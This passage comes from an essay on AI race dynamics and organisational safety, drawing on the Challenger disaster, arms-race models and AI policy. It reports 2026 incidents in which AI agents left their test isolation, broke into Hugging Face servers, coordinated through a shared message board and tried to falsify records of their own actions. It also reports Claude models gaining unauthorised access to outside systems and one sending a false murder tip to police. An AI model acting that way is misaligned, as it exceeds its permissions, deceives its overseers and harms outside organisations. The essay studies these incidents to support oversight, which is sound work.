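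Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the general formula. If *N* actors each have a probability *p* of making this mistake independently, the chance that someone acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Actors who could release the system | Chance that at least one does, if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
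| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

In the paper's model, the companies are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone, much as the highest bidder wins an auction. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought that a few "could do little harm" and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

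The formula overstates the danger if the actors tend to make the same mistakes. Frontier developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably not independent. If all five always agreed, the chance of release would fall back to 10%, but their agreement would be no more reassuring than one company's opinion.

If the five companies accepted a majority vote, the system would get out only if at least three misjudged it, which has a probability of less than 1%. Companies that can't consult each other could demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the required strength of evidence should increase with the number of others who could act. They also point out that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A poll of frontier developers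 would have this flaw, since many of the people most worried about AI have refused to build it.

The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent. Suppose a project is good, but any of five actors can veto it and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. There is then a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have this kind of veto.

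In an AI race, one developer's misjudgement can be enough to create a dangerous system. It can also be enough to block an agreement to pace development, which may need all the leading developers to join. Giving every country a veto over new AI models would make the opposite mistake more likely, because one country's misjudgement could block a useful model, and it would probably keep many useful ones from the public.

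Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their remedy of deferring to the group. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission to argue that people who act alone have usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues had already suggested that people may remember the successes better, and that past scholars may have been so deferential to authority that encouraging independent action helped. The historical argument is also weaker when the danger is extinction, because the world survived every mistake in that record.

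### The same errors can exaggerate the danger

Vivid dangers can seem more likely than they are. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people overestimated rare causes of death and wrongly thought that homicide killed more people than diabetes. Their errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each cause, although this correlation doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors. AI has never exterminated anyone, but millions of people have seen the *Terminator* films, in which it tries to. Yudkowsky complains that reporters bring up these films as if they were historical cases, a mistake he calls "generalization from fictional evidence". Such films can also reassure people, because the world is usually saved.

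Detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less likely. In the early 1980s, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. In the best-known experiment on this error, 89% of 88 students thought that Linda, a fictional former student activist, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Cheng, Fong and colleagues found the same error in a related test of 1,032 people that also used Linda.

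Many AI disaster stories are long chains of events. For example, a company builds a superintelligence, the system's goals turn out wrong, the tests miss this, and the system escapes. If a story has seven steps and each has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has only a 48% chance. People tend to guess higher, so a detailed scenario can frighten them more than it should.

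But a catastrophe does not have to follow any particular story. If there were seven independent routes to extinction, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 52%, and people tend to underestimate combined probabilities like this. Reassuring stories can also depend on several things all going right. For example, the claim that companies will spot the danger in time, rivals will stop and governments will enforce the pause is wrong if any one of those things doesn't happen.

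People who study these errors can still make them. Yudkowsky writes that he once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. By 2006 he thought this was "complete gibberish" and could not say where he had got the numbers.

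## How do organisations come to live with warning signs?

An organisation can drift into danger over several years without anyone in it making a large mistake. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying why NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault its engineers knew about. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation gradually comes to accept warning signs because nothing has yet gone wrong.

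### How damaged O-rings became acceptable

Rubber seals called O-rings, two to each joint, kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers assumed that the gas would never damage them. When it did, engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again.

| Date | What the engineers learned | What they and their managers concluded |
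|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In tests, the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have tightened | The second O-ring would hold if the first failed |
| November 1981 | Gas eroded an O-ring in flight | Test rings had sealed with deeper damage, so there was a safety margin |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded O-rings in two joints on one flight | Some erosion was normal and an acceptable risk |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past the first O-ring in two joints | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
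| April 1985 | One O-ring never sealed, and gas damaged the ring behind it | NASA formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each flight |

At each step they compared the new damage with what they had accepted last time. If they had compared it with the original design, which allowed no damage, even the first erosion would have counted as a failure. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan calling the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment". According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers' repeated fixes also seemed to work, because the shuttle kept coming back.

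Those safe returns were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. A shuttle programme with a 1-in-25 chance of disaster on each flight would complete 24 flights safely 38% of the time, and Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

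The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting until the O-rings were at least as warm as on the coldest previous flight, 53°F (12°C). NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. One of the managers told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

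Before the Challenger launch, the engineers could not prove that cold was dangerous because they had mostly compared flights that had damage. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found that all four launches at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. The engineers later complained that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when reviews normally required proof that it was safe.

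Feynman compared NASA's decisions before the Challenger disaster to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagreed, arguing that the engineers and managers had convinced themselves it was safe to fly. According to Psych Safety, an online guide to safety research, she found that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. If she is right, replacing the managers with more honest people would not have prevented the disaster.

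Vaughan blamed the beliefs that the engineers built up together, the schedule and budget pressures that staff took for granted, and "structural secrecy", the way a large organisation's division of labour keeps information from people who need it.

NASA had reacted very differently in January 1967, when a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. It flew no crew for more than 20 months while it redesigned the hatch so that a crew could get out quickly, removed flammable materials and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad. NASA could not explain away three deaths as it could a damaged seal on a shuttle that had landed safely. But it had used pure oxygen on its earlier crewed flights without a fire, so it had probably grown used to that danger too.

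Even after a long halt, an organisation may learn only about the last accident. NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months after the Challenger accident, but lost Columbia in 2003 because insulating foam had struck its wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that accidents are inevitable with some technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he described systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and in which trouble spreads faster than people can step in. Extra safeguards may not help much, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow concluded that humanity should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

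Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, took the opposite view after studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability organisations" worry about small failures, rehearse emergencies and let whoever knows most make the decision. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many more near-accidents than the Berkeley researchers would expect, and mostly sided with Perrow.

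AI developers look more like Perrow's systems than like aircraft carriers. Their agents work faster than people can supervise them and interact in ways their developers don't expect. Carriers also had decades to perfect their routines, while AI developers replace their most capable system every few months. Still, the habits the Berkeley researchers described take little effort to copy, and Perrow gives no reason to think a company is better off without them.

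*Predictable Surprises* (2004), by Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, examines disasters in which leaders already had the information they needed. Its examples include the attacks of 11 September 2001, which followed years of official warnings about airline security. Leaders may fail to recognise a threat, to prioritise it or to mobilise people against it. Prevention is unattractive because its drawbacks are certain and immediate, while nobody sees the disaster it averts. Competition makes this worse for an AI developer, because slowing down to take precautions also means losing ground to rivals.

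### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can find and exploit flaws in software. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but agents in earlier training runs had already begun leaving one another notes on a shared internal service. Most of the table comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The entry for 16 July comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

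| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the shared service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
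| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent of unknown origin had attacked it, and that it had told law enforcement | OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raised another alert | OpenAI investigated, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after testing resumed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI contacted them. The agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

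Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the test's automatic scorer would check those records. They succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small trials. If agents got better at this, staff could lose the records they check for warning signs.

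This case fits Vaughan's structural secrecy better than slow acceptance of a known risk. One team knew about the message board in May, and on-call staff knew in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July crash did not realise that it existed or why it mattered. All of this happened within eight weeks, whereas the O-ring risk took almost nine years to become accepted. The on-call staff had an excuse on 27 June, since they were watching a hacking test, where hacking was expected. OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge the early response. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have".

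Developers' response to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the task as intended, is an older habit and more like the O-ring case. They have known about the problem for about a decade, and they patch each case and carry on training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. A problem developers were used to could now lead a model to break into another company.

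### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start reviewing transcripts of its own tests on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had set up the tests and left them connected to the internet by mistake.

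That review covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found nothing else as serious, and the company has notified everyone affected.

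Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on the models' tendency to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and partly on recklessness in pursuit of a task. It notes that it had described milder forms of both flaws in the reports it publishes with new models. The flaws were apparently tolerable in each model, and then a later model showed them in a more serious form. That is close to Vaughan's pattern, although publishing the flaws also gave outsiders a chance to object.

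In October Anthropic disclosed less serious cases from evaluations and internal use. Models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data and evaded limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and says the company briefed the White House and notified each agency.

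One of those agencies was the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through the department's website. Anthropic's instructions had prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police system treated the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives.

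Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Of the 81 days, 72 passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, so for most of that time the company was not tolerating a warning sign. The nine days it then took to tell the police are harder to excuse.

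### What the companies paused and changed

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, Forlini reported in August (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It also locked away the main model involved, moved staff to security and alignment, put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold, and delayed its Astra model, which it has since released. Software that reads models' written reasoning now monitors many more training runs and tests. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

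Anthropic had begun making changes before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training for a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. After the July incidents it paused some tests and high-risk training. In October it suspended live internet access in internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

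Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledges a problem resembling the O-ring reviews. The company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed ones as false alarms. To study the effects of such flaws, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company has since made warnings harder to dismiss.

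All this work took time and money, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither company is stopping. Both now talk about pacing, and the largest developers have retreated from their earlier pledges to pause on their own.

### Who can stop a launch?

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff judges how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. It advises the company's leaders, who decide, and a committee of the board oversees those leaders. At Thiokol, too, the engineers could only advise, and their managers decided. Leaders need some power to overrule advisers, who can be too cautious. But leaders also answer for revenue and release dates, so the person who weighs a warning is often the one who would have to answer for the delay or lost revenue if they acted on it.

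Partners can also bypass the advisers. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft confirmed this two years later.

Written rules help less when the organisation that wrote them also interprets them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model with that rating could also work on its own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. NASA had a clearer rule in 1985, and its managers waived it.

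Frameworks mainly cover the release of models, but the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. The key decision was whether to stop a test, and on-call staff had to make it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced. It also brings OpenAI closer to the way a carrier deck operates, provided that nobody punishes an employee for halting an expensive run by mistake.

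Outsiders had no such power. OpenAI invited METR in, chose which dates it could investigate, and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse so many transcripts. It found the company forthcoming and stands by its conclusions. But it acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

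METR's remit also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, so it studied the agents' conduct. The only detailed account of how staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI. Companies often hold back details for good reasons, such as protecting their research or other people's systems. A permanent auditor with a duty of confidentiality could see those details without publishing them. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for audits, but President Trump described the agreement as "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce them in court.

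### What happens to people who object

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing six months before the Challenger disaster that the O-rings could cause a catastrophe. His colleagues shunned him after he testified, and he left the company. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, who had refused to approve the launch, but reinstated him after members of Congress intervened. He went on to lead the redesign of the boosters.

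AI companies have had a financial hold over dissenters. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them, and Sam Altman apologised. Anthropic admitted that summer that some of its severance agreements had included similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them.

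Jacob Coxon lost money in a more ordinary way when he resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Companies in many industries make staff wait for shares without intending to silence anyone, but the wait still makes it expensive to leave in protest.

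Fortune (2026) reported that two of Coxon's former colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, publicly confirmed some of his claims while still working at Anthropic. This is a good sign, because an organisation whose staff can say such things openly is more likely to notice that its standards have slipped. But an organisation can tolerate criticism without acting on it. Resignations can make the problem worse, because the staff who remain are on average more comfortable with the risk.

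California's Senate Bill 53 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report them internally. The main protection covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. It might not cover an engineer in another team who came across a warning sign, as happened at OpenAI in May.

### Learning or getting used to it?

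The companies can fairly reply that an organisation that had grown used to danger would not have acted as they did. OpenAI publicly called the break-in a "warning shot", published a detailed account of its own failures and let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts. Anthropic searched its records for problems and published what it found. In aviation, a rise in reports of near misses often means pilots trust the reporting system, so a company that reports more incidents is not necessarily more dangerous than one that reports none.

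However, NASA also investigated, documented and repaired each O-ring problem. Paperwork and repairs are part of how organisations normalise deviance, so they can't show that an organisation is learning. It takes several years to tell whether an organisation is learning or normalising deviance.

| What to watch | If the company is learning | If it is getting used to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Its standard for a serious incident | Stays where the company set it beforehand, or gets stricter | Shifts to fit whatever the latest model did |
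| Restarting after a pause | Depends on evidence that the repairs work | Happens on a set date or through an exception |
| Later incidents | Have new causes and do less harm | Repeat an old cause and do more harm |
| Discovery | Staff find problems sooner, and leaders hear of them | Outsiders or chance searches reveal them |
| Reviews before release | Sometimes end in a long delay or a cancelled model | Always end in a release |

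OpenAI handled its restart badly in July, when its agents escaped again a day after the repairs. It did better in August, when it kept its largest run on hold while it gathered evidence that the model would behave. Anthropic's October decision on internet access also depends on evidence and has no end date. Anthropic reasonably described the October cases as much less severe than those of July and September, but NASA's standard slipped because it compared each incident with the last one. It would be safer to judge incidents against a fixed scale, written before the next one happens.

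Anthropic seems to be finding problems faster. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, the earliest April one for about three and the Philadelphia tip for ten weeks. The apparent improvement may be partly an illusion, because a July incident found in September cannot have gone unnoticed for seven months. A better measure would be how many incidents staff catch on the day they happen.

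AI developers may not have years to watch for warning signs. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Nobody could learn from an extinction-level outcome, so developers have to learn from incidents that do little harm, which are the easiest to get used to.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the company's own findings. Vaughan could reconstruct NASA's reasoning only because the Challenger inquiry left a huge archive of documents, which she described to Times Higher Education as a rare opportunity. No such archive exists for AI companies. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in and other states asked it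 to preserve its documents, so part of the record may come out through the courts.

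## Why have governments not removed the pressure to race?

The standard remedy for a collective action problem is a rule that binds everyone. If every crew overfishes a lake because it expects the others to, a government can set quotas and fine the crews that exceed them. In Gan's model, a rule that held all three companies to the same pace cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Many AI developers want their governments to be able to impose such a rule. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for U.S. support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI down, but did not call for a slowdown yet.

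No government has regulated how fast its frontier developers proceed. A national rule would leave foreign rivals free to continue, so governments see themselves as in a race too. They also have weaknesses that would delay a rule even if no other country were building AI.

### How defence frightens the neighbours

No authority above states can make them follow common rules. A state that arms only to protect itself may frighten its neighbours into arming too, which can leave all of them less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, is less threatening to neighbours because it cannot be used to invade them.

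Defensive uses of AI are probably hard to tell apart from offensive ones, and AI may also give attackers an advantage. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for hackers to exploit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes. Some analysts fear that it could locate nuclear submarines or help attackers invent new biological weapons. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces, but a state that fears losing those forces may act too quickly in a crisis even if they are safe.

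Jervis also described a spiral of misperception. Each side knows that its own intentions are defensive and assumes the other side knows this too, so it sees the other's build-up as hostile without realizing that its own can look hostile too. Historians and political scientists disagree about how often this happens. According to the encyclopedia entry *arms race*, researchers have come to put more weight on strategic calculation than on psychological bias, even for the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War, the classic example of a spiral.

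Jervis contrasted the spiral with a situation in which the rival really is an aggressor and sees restraint as weakness. Arming makes matters worse in a spiral but helps prevent war when the rival is an aggressor. A government that cannot tell which situation it is in may prefer to arm, because failing to arm against an aggressor seems the more frightening mistake.

### Two races against rivals who were not racing

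Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and other refugee scientists urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists knew what his own team knew. That month, Hitler decided against an all-out effort, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022). His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war.

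By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German nuclear programme was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this as final while some reports remained unexplained. In November 1944, the head of an Allied mission that searched captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb. In *Book Review Roundtable*, three reviewers of a history of this intelligence work doubt that scientific intelligence settled the question. One points out that the Americans became confident only once they had access to German scientists.

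Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos once it was clear there was no race with Germany. The others carried on, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

According to the Bulletin's article, the scientists were right to start in 1942, given what they knew. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified a large effort. The decision to continue in 1944 is harder to defend as a response to Germany. Groves wanted proof that no German bomb existed, which spies could hardly provide before Germany's defeat, so there was no practical way to stop the race.

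After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Americans feared a "missile gap". Many experts believed that the Soviets were also far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

| Estimate of Soviet missiles in 1960 | Number |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, late 1957 | 500 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 100 |
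| CIA, early 1960 | 36 |
| Actually deployed by the end of 1960 | 2 |

In 1961 American intelligence found that the Soviet Union had four operational missiles, while the United States had about 40. The United States had never been behind during the supposed missile gap, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

The overestimate of Soviet missile numbers served several interests. The Air Force stood to benefit from a larger perceived threat, and its estimates were consistently higher than those of the other services. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap in his 1960 election campaign. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. Analysts also based their estimates on how many missiles the Soviet Union could build rather than how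 many it probably would.

Historians and campaigners often retell these two cases because the fears turned out to be wrong, but governments have also underestimated their rivals. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until Sputnik surprised him. Wohlstetter (1974) found that after the missile gap, American defence secretaries regularly underestimated how many offensive weapons the Soviet Union would deploy. So assuming that a rival is never racing would be foolish. A government can do better by investing in intelligence about the rival and deciding in advance what evidence would make it stop racing.

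### Does it help to know where a rival stands?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which competitors trade safety for performance and the best performer is certain to win. Here luck matters too, and the chance that a state wins is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*m* × lead</sup>),

where the lead is the difference in performance and *m* measures how decisive the race is. Suppose that two equal states keep every precaution and one then drops a tenth of them, which gives it a lead of 0.1. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 52%, so cutting corners is hardly worthwhile. If *m* is 20, its chance rises to 88%.

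As in the earlier race models, learning that a rival is close intensifies the race, while learning that it is distant can ease it. In a worked example with very hostile states, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when *m* is above about 6. Four historical cases illustrate the pattern.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa's hidden nuclear programme: lower risk | The missile race of the 1950s: higher risk |
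| **Capabilities public** | The space race after Sputnik: higher risk | States that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: lower risk |

One case in each cell is enough to illustrate a theory but not to test it. The missile case is also debatable. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have built less if the Soviet Union had proved its claims, but proof of a Soviet lead might equally have frightened it into building more.

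The model also suggests that a race becomes more decisive, and more dangerous, as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the project had become secret and much larger. The danger also grows if one state cares less than the other about avoiding a disaster, because even the more careful state then cuts some precautions to keep up.

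In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before learning to use it safely. In each period of their model, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn. A more powerful version improves the state's chance of winning but makes a disaster for both sides more likely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes this as a mixture of the security dilemma and a patent race.

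A state that has fallen behind can be dangerous, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that it will certainly lose if it waits, and that deploying now gives it a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Count a disaster as a loss of 1 and defeat as a loss of *e*. Its expected loss is *e* if it waits and 0.1 + 0.6*e* if it deploys, so it deploys if *e* is above 0.25. If its technology were worse and its chance of winning only 5%, it would deploy only if *e* were above about 0.67. The dangerous laggard is therefore fairly capable and hostile enough to consider defeat a large loss. If it catches up, it can use the same technology more safely, and the risk falls. A less hostile or weaker laggard deploys only once it has caught up, so closing the gap raises the risk.

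Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one invented example, mildly hostile states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, and hold it back if the chance is above about 20%. Researchers who cut the danger per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Very hostile states often deploy even when the danger is high, and then safer technology helps.

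| Change | Raises the risk when | Lowers the risk when |
|---|---|---|
| The state behind catches up | It had been too weak, or not hostile enough, to gamble | It was hostile and capable enough to gamble |
| States learn each other's capabilities | They are close and a small lead decides the race | They are far apart, or luck matters a lot |
| The technology becomes somewhat safer | States that had held it back now deploy it | States would have deployed it anyway |

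The two models give different results for close races because they treat capability differently. In the first, capability is fixed, so a small lead tempts both states to cut precautions. In the second, a state that catches up has learned more, which makes it safer. In both, hostility makes races more dangerous.

The United States restricts chip exports to try to keep China behind. According to the second model, if China were both hostile and capable enough to gamble, keeping it slightly behind could be the worst position. Stafford and his co-authors warn against using such results to try to control the gap, and think reducing the hostility may work better.

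### What Washington has done

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, for almost three weeks. OpenAI then had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought it had similar capabilities.

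The government can therefore stop a model quickly when it wants to. But it acted case by case, and Nolan describes an administration restricting and releasing models with few rules and little transparency. Such interventions can delay one release without reducing the pressure to race. Quotas work because each crew knows the others face the same limit, but a company that cannot predict what officials will allow its rivals to do has no reason to slow down.

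In September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders called for slower development, but President Trump resisted. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, which carries an Associated Press report, describes the White House as unwilling to lose its edge over China. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The accord that companies signed at the White House that month did not limit the speed of development.

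The administration has not always acted as if it believed that the winner of the AI race would rule the world. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged senators to keep advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200 out of China. His testimony, Chhabra (2025), *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, called chips the main controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The administration has since allowed Nvidia to ship H200s to China under certain conditions. That decision is hard to reconcile with a belief that the winner would rule the world, so commercial interests probably also shape the policy.

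The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states have written their own. California, New York and Illinois now have transparency laws for large developers. Many companies would prefer federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones. Their complaint about having to follow up to 50 sets of rules is reasonable, but preemption without a strong national standard would remove protections. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

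AI companies and investors have committed money to the dispute. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic has promised substantial funding for its own legislative proposals. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. The newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well, although AI was the deciding issue in few races.

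The new Congress could consider the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems that show warning signs listed in the bill, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement his priority. Either bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

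### What China says and does
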